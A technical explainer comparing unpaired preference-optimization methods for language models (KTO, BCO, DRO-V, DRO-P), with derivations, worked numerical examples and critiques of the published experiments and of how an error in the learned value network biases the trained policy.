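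Computing a separate, exact z0 for each prompt, instead of sharing one across a batch, would barely help. At the tilted optimum, the KL divergence is 0.03 for the easy prompt and 0.07 for the hard one, a much smaller difference than the gap in V*. The larger problem here is that KTO's z0 measures only how far the policy has moved, whereas V* also depends on how well the reference policy already did. The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for a log with mostly thumbs-down ratings, but they are also the same for every prompt.

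### Binary classifier optimization

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) treats the problem as predicting the rating. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use s = τ·log-ratio as the score of a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down, with the usual cross-entropy loss:

thumbs-up: −log σ(s − δ)

thumbs-down: −log σ(−(s − δ))

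The number δ is the *reward shift*. If a thumbs-up response with score s_w and a thumbs-down response with score s_l answer the same prompt, the sum of their two losses is always greater than their DPO loss, −log σ(s_w − s_l). To see why, multiply out:

(1 + e^(−(s_w − δ)))·(1 + e^(s_l − δ)) = 1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) + e^(−(s_w − δ)) + e^(s_l − δ)

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The last two terms are the error, and their sum is smallest when δ lies halfway between s_w and s_l. For scores of 4 and 0, the DPO loss is 0.02, while the BCO loss is 0.71 with δ = 0 and 0.25 with δ = 2. The shift tightens the bound but leaves it loose, so the two losses are not guaranteed to have the same best policy.

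The ideal δ differs from pair to pair. Single-response data contain no pairs, so Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average scores of all thumbs-up and all thumbs-down records, smoothed over training. This again replaces a prompt-dependent number with one shared by all prompts.

The error is easiest to see when all responses to a prompt are equally good, so that the best policy is the unchanged reference. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, an easy one where every response pleases 90% of users and a hard one where every response pleases 10%. Cross-entropy moves s − δ toward the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which are +2.2 for the easy prompt and −2.2 for the hard one. By symmetry δ is zero, so at τ = 1 training pushes the policy toward making every easy response nine times as likely as under the reference and every hard response one ninth as likely.

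The DPO bound assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the same prompts. Jung and colleagues note that a model that writes well but codes badly will instead collect thumbs-up on writing prompts and thumbs-down on coding prompts. BCO's second component therefore multiplies the loss of each thumbs-down record by the odds that its prompt receives a thumbs-up. Logistic regression on embeddings from a small text-embedding model predicts these odds from the prompt alone.

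In the example, the weight is 9 for the easy prompt and 1/9 for the hard one. The classifier's target becomes the response's log-odds minus the prompt's log-odds, which is correctly zero for both prompts. Although BCO has no component called a value network, its prompt classifier uses information from other prompts to supply a learned baseline for each prompt. The drawback is that the hard prompt carries one ninth of the easy prompt's total weight, so the model learns least from the prompts where it most needs to improve.

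The experiments support the weighting. Jung and colleagues built datasets in which many thumbs-up records came from one family of tasks and many thumbs-down records came from another. With only a quarter of the data balanced between ratings, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse than its starting point on the tasks that supplied the thumbs-down records, while full BCO improved it. In a separate test against responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2% of comparisons after plain cross-entropy training, 13.8% with the shift alone, 14.8% with the weighting alone and 16.2% with both.

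### The case for doing without a value network

KTO's main practical advantage is simplicity. It needs neither a value network nor a reward model, and it updates on one response at a time. Its gradient weight never exceeds λ_y·τ/4 and shrinks toward zero as the log-ratio moves away from z0. If a user clicks thumbs-up by mistake on a terrible response, and the policy has lowered that response's log-ratio to 50 below z0, KTO gives the record about 1/38 of the maximum weight at τ = 0.1. With a squared residual, the record's weight would instead grow as the log-ratio fell further.

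Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct ratings that are hard to learn, and so underfit. In their tests, the benefit outweighed this drawback. When they replaced σ with log σ, which keeps a strong gradient on badly fitted records, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

Their theoretical argument about contradictory ratings is weaker. They prove that when most people prefer response A and a minority prefers B, DPO's best policy may still favour B, while a KTO update always makes A relatively more likely. If 60% of people prefer A, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, DPO's optimum at τ = 1 raises A to 0.39, which still leaves B ahead. At τ = 0.1, the optimum gives A 0.96. B keeps its lead at τ = 1 mainly because the penalty for leaving the reference is strong, not because the ratings are noisy.

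KTO performs well with single responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which removed 72% of the training data. KTO still won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs, though the margins of error overlap. On UltraFeedback, KTO with one response per prompt scored 50.0% on GSM8K, against 40.0% for DPO. Even with z0 fixed at zero, a crude reference point, KTO scored 49.5%.

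However, these tests favored a shared baseline. The datasets consisted of pairs, and the conversion labelled the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable, so every prompt had the same approval rate, 50%, before the subsampling. Where approval rates differed between prompts, as in the BCO experiments, KTO did much worse, and DRO also beat it in a test that labelled responses by comparing their scores with the batch average.

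### Unpaired methods in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these losses to new models and new kinds of feedback. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) aims to make reasoning models more factual. It builds on KTO partly because KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token, pose a harder problem because nobody can compute their log-probabilities exactly. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with a sampled estimate of a lower bound (the ELBO). Its method, ELBO-KTO, also replaces z0 with the mini-batch's average estimated log-ratio, which requires no mismatched responses and no extra computation. The 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model trained with ELBO-KTO won 65.9% of comparisons with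 the original model on one dataset and 62.3% on another, according to an automatic judge.

Jindal and colleagues prove that, among baselines that are constant across a batch, the batch average minimizes the noise from sampling the ELBO. The proof does not cover baselines that vary by prompt, so it does not resolve the objection about easy and hard prompts.

Personalization uses unpaired data without any ratings. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat one user's past writing as positive examples and other users' writing as negative ones. Much of the other users' writing is also acceptable to the target user, so penalizing all of it would damage general ability. Their method, C-BPO, estimates this overlapping share, α, and subtracts α times the loss that the target user's own texts would incur if treated as negatives. It outperformed the baselines,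 including KTO and BCO, on five writing tasks.

C-BPO also changes the reference point. Ma and colleagues found that BCO's δ drifts toward the larger group when negatives far outnumber positives, so they track each group's average score separately and use the midpoint. Jung and colleagues' formula already weights the two groups equally, so δ drifts only if an implementation pools the records before averaging. Both versions use a single δ for all prompts.

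### Bias in logged user feedback

The KTO and BCO experiments converted existing comparisons and scores into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Real users choose whether to rate a response, and few do. If 80% of users are satisfied with a response, but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate it, only half of the logged ratings will be thumbs-up.

If the fourfold difference applies to every response to a prompt, it lowers each response's log-odds by the same amount, log 4. In a classifier such as BCO, a separate baseline for each prompt can absorb this shift. A shared baseline can absorb it only if the difference is the same on all prompts. If users' tendency to rate depends on the response itself, for instance because they skip long answers, no baseline can remove the bias.

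Passive signals such as copying an answer are more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who does not copy an answer may still have liked it, so the log contains no certain negatives. They also note that people copy factual answers far more often than conversational ones, however satisfied they are.

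The second problem changes the scale of the ratings as well as their level. If satisfied users copy half of factual answers but only 5% of conversational ones, the same difference in quality produces a rating difference ten times smaller for conversational answers. Subtracting V(x) does not correct the scale. The tilted optimum is the same as if τ were ten times larger for conversational prompts, so training barely changes the model on them.

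Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies a response when the user both likes it and is inclined to act, neither of which is observed. A separate network estimates the probability of each, and the reward model learns from the resulting estimates of whether users liked the answers they didn't copy. They prove that the method is unbiased if these estimates are correct. But only the product of the two probabilities can be recovered from the log. If 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those copy it, the copy rate is 8%, the same as if 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. Telling these cases apart depends on assumptions built into the networks. The reported gains come from simulated copying on datasets with known ratings, where the results could be checked against true preferences.

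## Direct reward optimization, 2024

KTO compares every response in a batch with the same reference point. Direct reward optimization (DRO) instead gives each prompt its own baseline. Richemond and colleagues published DRO in May 2024 as a framework whose loss can lead to several algorithms. The main one, DRO-V, trains a value network to learn the baseline while it trains the policy. A simpler variant, DRO-P, trains only the policy.

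### The loss and its unique minimum

The DRO loss is half the average squared residual:

L(π,V) = ½·E_μ[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − τ·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

The average is over prompts and the responses that the behaviour policy μ generates for them. This objective is path consistency learning with one action per episode and a fixed reference policy. The squared term doesn't include probabilities under μ, so training needs the logged responses but not the model that generated them.

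Richemond and colleagues prove that if μ and π_ref can produce the same responses, then the tilted optimum π* and the log-partition value V* are the only pair with the lowest possible loss. The proof is short:

1. The loss is an average of squares, so it is never negative. At π* and V* every residual is zero, because that is the optimality equation. The loss is therefore zero, its minimum.
2. Suppose another pair, π and V, also has zero loss. Then its residual is zero for every response that μ can produce, and so for every response that π_ref can produce.
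3. By the converse theorem from path consistency learning, zero residuals on all of those responses leave only V(x) = τ·log Z(x), because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. So V = V* and π = π*.

The proof puts no constraint on V, so a developer can train the policy and the value as separate networks to reduce the same loss, without computing Z(x).

Without the condition on μ, zero loss does not guarantee the correct V. Take the earlier example with five possible responses, where the three approved ones hold half of the reference's probability, and suppose μ produces only those three. At τ = 1 the correct V is 0.62, which raises their total probability from 50% to 73%. But V = 1 also gives zero loss, with a policy identical to the reference. So does V = 2, with a policy that cuts the approved responses to 18% and gives the other 82% to responses that users dislike. Any V above 0.31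 gives zero loss, because the log contains no data on the other two responses.

Language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the condition formally holds if μ sampled its responses without restriction. Many services exclude unlikely tokens when they sample, and the condition then fails. The theorem also applies to the average over all the responses μ could generate, but with one logged response per prompt, many wrong pairs of π and V still fit the data perfectly.

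### The value that best fits the current policy

During training the policy is not yet π*, and the value network is not yet fitting V*. To see what it does fit, hold the policy fixed and find the number v that minimizes the loss on one prompt. The loss is ½·E_μ[(R − v)²], where R = r − τ·log-ratio. Its derivative with respect to v is v − E_μ[R], which is zero when v is the average of R. This is the *best-fit value*:

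V^π(x) = E_μ[ r(x,y) − τ·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and V^π is just the average rating of the logged responses. It changes with every update to the policy. Substituting the optimality equation for r shows how far it is from V*:

V*(x) − V^π(x) = τ·E_μ[ log( π(y|x)/π*(y|x) ) ]

The gap is zero when π reaches π* and can be positive or negative before then. The table follows a prompt on which users approve of half the reference policy's responses, with τ = 1 and logged responses sampled from the reference policy. The last column gives J(π), the KL-regularized score that π would get on its own responses.

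| Share of approved responses under π | Best-fit value V^π | Score J(π) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 73% (the tilted optimum) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the policy has gone too far. Its score has dropped to 0.53, yet the best-fit value has risen to 1.01, higher than the best possible rating. The value rises because half of the logged responses are disapproved, and this policy has made those responses five times rarer. Their log-ratios are therefore large and negative, which raises the average of R.

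So V^π is not the current policy's value in the usual reinforcement learning sense. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point about a similar token-level loss in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. They note that the fitted value matches the policy's own value only if that policy generated the data. The mismatch does not change the optimum for DRO, because at π* the residual is zero for every response, so any μ with the right support gives the same average.

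The value network's target therefore changes as the policy trains. On a hard prompt with a 5% approval rate and τ = 0.1, the target begins at 0.05 and ends at 0.70. The network cannot learn 0.70 from the ratings in advance, because the target rises only as the policy moves away from the reference. When the logged responses were sampled from the reference policy, V^π is exactly the mean rating plus τ·KL(π_ref‖π).

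### DRO-V

DRO-V reduces the loss by gradient descent on two networks. In the experiments, each step used 32 records:

1. Draw the records at random from the log.
2. Compute V(x) with the value network, and the log-ratio with the policy and the frozen reference.
3. Compute the residual δ = r − V(x) − τ·log-ratio for each record.
4. Move the value network's weights in the direction δ·∇V(x).
5. Move the policy's weights in the direction δ·∇log π(y|x).

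Suppose V(x) is 0.6, τ is 1, and the policy makes a response 1.2 times as likely as the reference does. Since log 1.2 is about 0.18, a thumbs-up gives a residual of 1 − 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.22, which slightly raises both V(x) and the response's probability. A thumbs-down gives 0 − 0.6 − 0.18 = −0.78, which lowers both by more.

A high rating in a single record may be due to an easy prompt or a good response. The value network receives only the prompt, so it can learn only what ratings have in common across responses and across similar prompts. Ideally, it accounts for the prompt's difficulty, and the policy accounts for the response's quality. The loss doesn't guarantee this split, since the policy could also fit a high rating on an easy prompt by making the logged response more likely.

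#### The squared penalty

The policy's step has two parts:

δ·∇log π = (r − V(x))·∇log π − (τ/2)·∇(log-ratio)²

The first part looks like an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. The second part pulls the log-ratio of each logged response toward zero. If μ were the current policy, the average pull would equal the gradient of the usual KL penalty. With logged data the two differ, sometimes by a lot. If the policy lowers a response's probability from 0.01 under π_ref to 0.0001, half the squared log-ratio is 10.6, while the response's contribution to KL(π‖π_ref) is only about −0.0005, because the KL penalty weights each response by its probability under the policy.

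This is why one cannot simply run an on-policy method, with its KL penalty, on a log. In the earlier example, the prompt has a 50% approval rate, τ = 1, and the log comes from the reference. If a single weight θ controls the policy and equals the log-odds of writing an approved response, the reference has θ = 0 and the tilted optimum has θ = 1. After subtracting the mean rating of 0.5, the logged ratings push θ upward by 0.25 on average, however large θ already is. The KL penalty pulls it back by θ·q·(1 − q), where q is the share of approved responses, which never exceeds 0.224. The push is always stronger, so the policy moves toward 100% approved responses despite the penalty. With the squared penalty and the best-fit value, the total push is 0.25·(1 − θ), which reaches zero at the correct policy, θ = 1.

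Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, observed the same kind of failure. Their method, AGRO, uses a squared loss closely related to DRO's, and two of DRO's authors worked on it. In a small problem with data from the reference policy, AGRO converged to the tilted optimum, while a policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a fixed set of the starting model's responses to mathematics problems. AGRO reached higher peak performance than the KL-penalized method, and a version with no penalty collapsed after repeated passes over the data. With fresher data, which mixed new responses with some replayed from earlier in training, they found no significant difference between the two penalties.

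#### Rescaling the policy's step

The policy's step in the exact gradient of the loss has an extra factor of τ, because the residual contains the log-ratio multiplied by τ. At τ = 0.1, this factor would make the policy learn ten times more slowly relative to the value network. DRO-V divides the factor out, as in step 5 above. Richemond and colleagues report that this worked better and suspect that the original loss is badly conditioned, meaning much more sensitive to one network's weights than to the other's. Schulman and colleagues had encountered the same imbalance on Atari games.

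The published experiments give little evidence of how much the rescaling helps. Most of them use τ = 1, where the factor is 1. They also use the Adafactor optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so should cancel most of any constant factor.

The pseudocode for DRO-V mistakenly gives the squared penalty a coefficient of ½. After the rescaling, it should be τ/2, as in the formula above. Unless τ = 1, code that followed the pseudocode would train the policy with a penalty of strength 1 and the value network with a penalty of strength τ, so the two networks would no longer be fitted to the same equation. Implementing DRO-V from the loss avoids this error.

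### DRO-P

A second network costs memory and computation, so Richemond and colleagues also tried to remove it. If V(x) always equals the best-fit value, the loss becomes the variance that also underlies the squared loss for pairs:

L(π, V^π) = ½·E_x[ Var_μ( r(x,y) − τ·log-ratio ) ]

This variance is over different responses to the same prompt, so a single response cannot provide an unbiased estimate.

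DRO-P uses the variance across a batch of different prompts instead, which changes the objective. The variance across a batch is the average variance within prompts, which DRO should minimize, plus the variance of V^π between prompts. The second term penalizes the policy because some prompts are easier than others. Equivalently, DRO-P fits the best single constant to the whole batch and uses it as every prompt's baseline. Richemond and colleagues note that a constant recovers the optimal policy if the value is the same for all prompts.

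At τ = 1, the value is 0.93 for an easy prompt with a 90% approval rate and 0.16 for a hard one with a 10% rate. At the tilted optimum, the variance within each prompt is zero, but half the variance across the two prompts is still about 0.075. DRO-P can reduce this by moving away from the optimum. Its first step from there lowers the share of approved responses on the easy prompt below the correct 96% and raises it on the hard prompt above the correct 23%.

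The pseudocode for DRO-P also differs from its loss. It uses τ where the loss implies τ/2, and it doesn't subtract the batch's mean rating. Leaving out the mean does little harm when the ratings average zero, as they did in the experiments. If thumbs-down were coded as 0 and thumbs-up as 1, the update would make every approved response more likely without making any response less likely, apart from the effect of the penalty.

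Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P did not collapse and could beat the starting model, but was less competitive than DRO-V. They give no win rates for DRO-P.

The variance loss works when each prompt has several responses. Tang and colleagues prove that the tilted optimum is its unique minimum, again assuming the right support. AGRO estimates the baseline for each response from the other responses to the same prompt. They identify DRO's loss as the way to handle one response per prompt, but focus on two or more because this is simpler to implement and needs no auxiliary value network.

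### Results against KTO

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from various language models and scores from GPT-4. Richemond and colleagues split it into records of one prompt, one response and one score, and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset. If one response scores one standard deviation higher than another to the same prompt, training at τ = 1 should therefore multiply the ratio of its probability to the other's by e ≈ 2.7.

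The researchers trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, starting from versions that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The smaller model trained for 40,000 steps and the larger for 20,000. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and kept the one that did best against the starting model. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the comparisons by choosing the more helpful of two responses to a prompt.

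KTO needs thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, so Richemond and colleagues labelled a response desirable if its score was above the average of its batch. They tried three values of τ for KTO on the smaller model and used the best, 5.0, for both model sizes. DRO-V used τ = 1.

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
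| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

The margins are standard deviations over five sets of 1,000 test prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. DRO-V wins at both sizes, but its lead is smaller with the larger model. Against the starting model, the lead falls from 11.4 points to 3.3. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a large advantage on much bigger models.

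The paper also includes eight prompts with a response from each method. Richemond and colleagues describe DRO-V's responses as slightly more helpful and focused, and they attribute the judge's preferences to a mixture of helpfulness and concision, but DRO-V's response is the longer one in all eight. When one prompt asks whether a lukewarm book review is good or bad, KTO's model answers "Good Review", while DRO-V's model writes a long paragraph that calls the tone positive overall. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, and the experiments did not control for length, so some of DRO-V's measured lead may come from the length of its responses.

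### Sensitivity to τ and the learning rates

The remaining experiments used the smaller model. This table shows win rates against the starting model for different penalty strengths.

| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

DRO-V's worst setting still beats KTO's best, but the pattern for DRO-V is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the starting model's scores on each prompt followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge always preferred the higher score, the tilted optimum would raise the average score by 1/τ. Against the starting model, it would win 56% of comparisons at τ = 5, 76% at τ = 1, and nearly all of them at τ = 0.1.

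The low figure at τ = 0.1 is unsurprising, because the optimum there multiplies relative probabilities by e^10 ≈ 22,000 for each standard deviation of reward and concentrates on responses that a log may not contain. The high figure at τ = 5 is harder to explain, because a penalty that strong should keep the model close to where it started. The code may have had the same slip as the pseudocode, in which case the policy's penalty had strength 1 in all three runs. Or the policy may have learned to imitate good and bad logged responses alike, many of which came from stronger models. A value that is too low causes this by making most residuals positive. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, so the win rates alone are weak evidence that DRO-V found the tilted optimum.

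The learning rates mattered less. Setting both networks' rates to 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.0005 gave win rates of 73.7%, 78.7%, 78.9% and 78.4%. Changing only the value network's rate over the same fifty-fold range gave 76.8%, 78.0%, 78.9% and 79.1%, a spread of only 2.3 points. The win rate rose slightly with each increase, which agrees with the Trust-PCL finding that the value should learn at least as fast as the policy. This also makes sense because V has to keep up with V^π, which changes as the policy trains.

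### What the value network contributed

In the most informative experiment, Richemond and colleagues compared separate networks for the policy and the value with a single network whose policy logits also served as value outputs. They tested each design with separate values and with one value shared by the whole batch. These runs lasted only 10,000 steps, so the best result is a little below the main one.

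| Win rate against the starting model | Separate values | One value per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| One network | 55.5% | 57.6% |

(The paper describes the separate values inconsistently, in one place as a value per token and in another as a value that depends on the prompt. The loss requires one value per prompt.)

Using two networks made the largest difference, 14.5 points or more. The two-network version with separate values beat its one-network counterpart in 74.7% of direct comparisons. This fits the difficulty Guo and colleagues had reported in training a pretrained model's logits as Q-values, where the same outputs must both express token preferences and predict ratings. Richemond and colleagues found it counterintuitive that sharing parameters hurt.

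With two networks, separate values added 4.5 points and won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the shared value. This is the direct evidence that a prompt-dependent baseline helps, though the effect is modest. With a single network, separate values did slightly worse than a shared one, so a learned value is useful only if the network can learn it well.

Even the version with one value per batch had a 72.1% win rate against the starting model after 10,000 steps, while the best KTO run reached 67.5% with up to 40,000 steps. The lack of a separate baseline for each prompt therefore can't explain most of KTO's deficit at this size, although Richemond and colleagues present it as KTO's central flaw. A likelier cause is that DRO-V was trained on the actual scores, while KTO was trained only on whether each score was above average.

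### How closely the tests resemble user ratings

Converting scores to labels put KTO at a disadvantage in three ways. First, a response slightly above the average gets the same label as one far above it, which discards most of the information in the scores. Second, the labels are noisy because the average of 32 normalized scores varies between batches, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A response that scores 0.1 above the dataset's mean would count as desirable in about seven batches out of ten and undesirable in the rest. Third, responses to different prompts are compared with each other, so mediocre answers to easy prompts are labeled desirable and good answers to hard prompts undesirable.

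Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't record degrees of quality, and they depend on how hard the prompt is, so a fair test would give both methods the same binary labels. DRO-V would then lose the graded scores, and the experiments don't show how much of its lead would remain. Binary ratings from users are also noisier than scores from a single model. Noise doesn't move the minimum of DRO's expected loss, but it makes each residual a less reliable measure of a response's quality.

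The models were small even for 2024, and all the results come from one dataset. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for tests on the largest models. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) reran DRO and KTO as baselines for their own method in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, but they used the same dataset and T5 models of similar size.

The training data differed from a user log mainly in that prompts could recur. UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, and Richemond and colleagues split them into separate records without removing the repeats. The value network could therefore be trained on both a good and a bad response to the same prompt, which rules out wrong pairs of π and V. Ethayarajh and colleagues had tested KTO with a single response per prompt, but the DRO paper contains no such test. In a real log, the network would have to predict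 most values from ratings of other prompts, and its errors would probably be larger. The DRO paper addresses such errors only in theory, with a bound on how far they can move the policy.

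## What an error in the learned value does to the policy

DRO's uniqueness proof assumes that the value network can match V*(x) exactly. A real network has some error ε(x), so V(x) = V*(x) + ε(x). When training uses a fixed dataset, this error changes the policy that training converges to, whereas in on-policy training an error in the baseline only adds noise. The size of the change depends on how much of the model's possible output the dataset covers.

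### How the error enters the update

DRO-V moves the policy along the average of (r − V(x) − τ·log-ratio)·∇log π(y|x) over the log. An error of ε(x) in the value changes this average by

−ε(x)·E_μ[ ∇log π(y|x) ]

Zhang derives the same term for a closely related loss, provided the value prediction does not depend on the response it is compared with. As with an ordinary baseline, the error has no effect on average if the current policy generated the responses, because ∇log π then averages to zero. If μ generated them, that average is generally not zero, and the term is a bias that more records won't remove.

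E_μ[∇log π] is the direction in which imitating the logged responses would move the model. Moving in this direction makes those responses more likely, whatever their ratings. A learned value that is too low therefore adds some imitation to the training, while one that is too high subtracts some, which moves the model away from its logged responses, including the ones that users approved.

If the reference policy generated the logged responses, π and μ are the same at the first update, so an error in the learned value has no effect on average. An average effect appears as π moves away from the reference.

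Once the policy reaches π*, r − τ·log-ratio equals V*(x) for every response, so the average update with a baseline b is (V*(x) − b)·E_μ[∇log π*]. This update pushes the policy off the optimum unless b equals V*(x) or π* itself generated the log. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of updates with a KL penalty, the optimum can be a fixed point only if the baseline there equals V* or each record is weighted in proportion to π*/μ. Without the KL penalty, no baseline works, because r − b cannot be zero for both good and bad responses.

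Zhang points out that the error does not average out, even on-policy, when each response's contribution is divided by its length T, a common way to keep long responses from dominating. The average of ∇log π/T over the policy's own responses is the gradient of the average of 1/T, so a value that is too low pushes the model toward shorter responses, and one that is too high pushes it toward longer ones.

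### The policy that a wrong value produces

Richemond and colleagues work out where training ends if V stays fixed at a wrong number. Call the resulting policy π_V, and write δ(y) for the residual of response y. On one prompt the loss is ½·Σ_y μ(y|x)·δ(y)². Raising π(y|x) slightly changes the loss at the rate

−τ·μ(y|x)·δ(y)/π(y|x)

At the minimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one response to another would lower the loss. So μ(y|x)·δ(y)/π_V(y|x) is a constant. Multiplying by π_V(y|x) and summing over responses shows that the constant is the average residual, E_μ[δ]. By the definition of the best-fit value, this average is V^π(x) − V(x) with π = π_V. Call it g. Then

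δ(y) = g·π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)

and, putting back the definition of the residual,

π_V(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( [ r(x,y) − g·π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ]/τ )

This is the tilted optimum for altered ratings. If V is too low, g is positive, and each response's rating falls in proportion to how often the policy generates it relative to how often it appears in the log. If V is too high, g is negative, and each rating rises in proportion to the same ratio.

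A bound on the damage follows from the optimality equation for π*, which turns the residual into

τ·log( π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x) ) = V*(x) − V(x) − δ(y)

Only δ(y) varies between responses. Let D be the largest distance between any response's residual and the average residual g. Then log(π_V/π*) stays within D/τ of a single constant. Both policies add up to 1, so log(π_V/π*) cannot be positive for every response or negative for every response, and the constant itself can be at most D/τ away from zero. Adding the two distances gives the bound that Richemond and colleagues prove:

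|log( π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x) )| ≤ (2/τ)·max_y | g·( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

### Two responses with ratings of 1 and 0

Suppose a prompt has one good response, rated 1, and one bad response, rated 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, both appear equally often in the logged data, and τ is 1. As in the earlier examples with a 50% approval rate, the correct value is 0.62 and the tilted optimum gives the good response a probability of 0.73.

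With V fixed, the probability p of the good response must satisfy the condition that μ·δ/π is the same for both responses:

(1 − V − log 2p)/p = (−V − log 2(1 − p))/(1 − p)

Solving this numerically gives the following results. The residuals are those at the first step, when the policy still equals the reference.

| Fixed V | First residual, good | First residual, bad | Final p | Largest \|log(π_V/π*)\| | Bound |
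|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

In the first step, the policy learns only from the good response if V = 0, and only from the bad one if V = 1. The average push on the log-odds of the good response is 0.25 in all three cases, as expected when the log matches the current policy. The runs separate later. With V = 0, the policy stops improving when p reaches about 0.66. There, the best-fit value would still give an upward push of 0.087, but V is 0.55 too low for this policy, so the policy also imitates the log, which pulls p back toward 50% with equal strength.

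An error in the learned value does little harm here. The KL-regularized score J is 0.607 with V = 0 and 0.610 with V = 1, against 0.620 at the optimum. Setting V = 0 gives an error of 0.62, as large as the value itself, but lowers the score by only about 2%. The effect is small because the log covers both responses well and their probabilities must add up to 1, so training can't raise both or lower both.

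### Where the bound is loose

In this example the bound is at most 1.5 times the true deviation. It becomes much looser when a response is far rarer in the log than under the policy, because that one response sets the bound for all the others.

Suppose two responses are equally good, both with a rating of 0, and the reference again gives each a probability of 50%. The correct value is 0, and the reference is already optimal at τ = 1. Suppose also that the logged responses came from another model, and 99% of the records contain the first response. If V is fixed at −0.5, training raises the probability of the first response to 78% and lowers that of the second to 22%. The second response is then 2.3 times less likely than it should be, while the bound allows a factor of 13.

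The average residual g at the end of this run is only 0.06, although V is wrong by 0.5, because the policy has changed to fit the wrong value on the response that dominates the log. A small average training residual is therefore weak evidence that the value is right. The bound is also hard to use as a check on V. It compares V with the best-fit value of the policy that V produced, so nobody can evaluate it before training, and evaluating it afterwards requires the ratio π_V/μ for every possible response.

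The bound also requires every response the reference can produce to have some chance of appearing in the log, because the derivation divides by μ(y|x). In the earlier example, the log held only approved responses. With V = 1 and the policy still equal to the untrained reference, every logged residual is zero, so g is zero even though the policy is wrong.

### Errors on the low side and on the high side

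As V falls without limit, imitation dominates and π_V approaches μ, so at worst the policy copies the log. In the two-response example, each response then has a probability of 0.5. As V rises, the policy moves away from the log without a similar limit. In the same example, V = 3 gives the good response a probability of 0.97. When there are many more possible responses than the log contains, moving away from the log means moving toward text that nobody rated.

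This is a reason to keep the value low when it is uncertain. Arnal et al., in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that AsymRE, an update with an adjustable baseline, improves the policy as long as the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains the effect as an added loss, the same term as above, that makes the model imitate responses from an older version of itself.

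Yet V* is never below the reference's average rating, so when the reference wrote the logged responses, the guarantee for AsymRE excludes the correct baseline for DRO (unless all responses have equal ratings). The difference comes from DRO's squared penalty. Without any penalty, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that with ratings of 1 and −1 this drives the model's logits toward minus infinity, and argues that adding a baseline works by partly ignoring the negative examples. In DRO, a thumbs-down response stops lowering its own probability when its log-ratio reaches −V/τ. At τ = 1 and V = 0.62, this leaves the response with 54% of its reference probability. At V = 0, the log-ratio is already at this stopping point when training starts, so the thumbs-down data initially has no effect.

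A value network trained alongside the policy will often underestimate the value. If the logged responses came from the reference policy, the best-fit value rises during training, and a network that lags behind it will be too low. The policy then imitates the logged responses more than it should. This does little harm if those responses are good, but on a prompt where users rejected 95% of them, the extra imitation mostly copies rejected responses.

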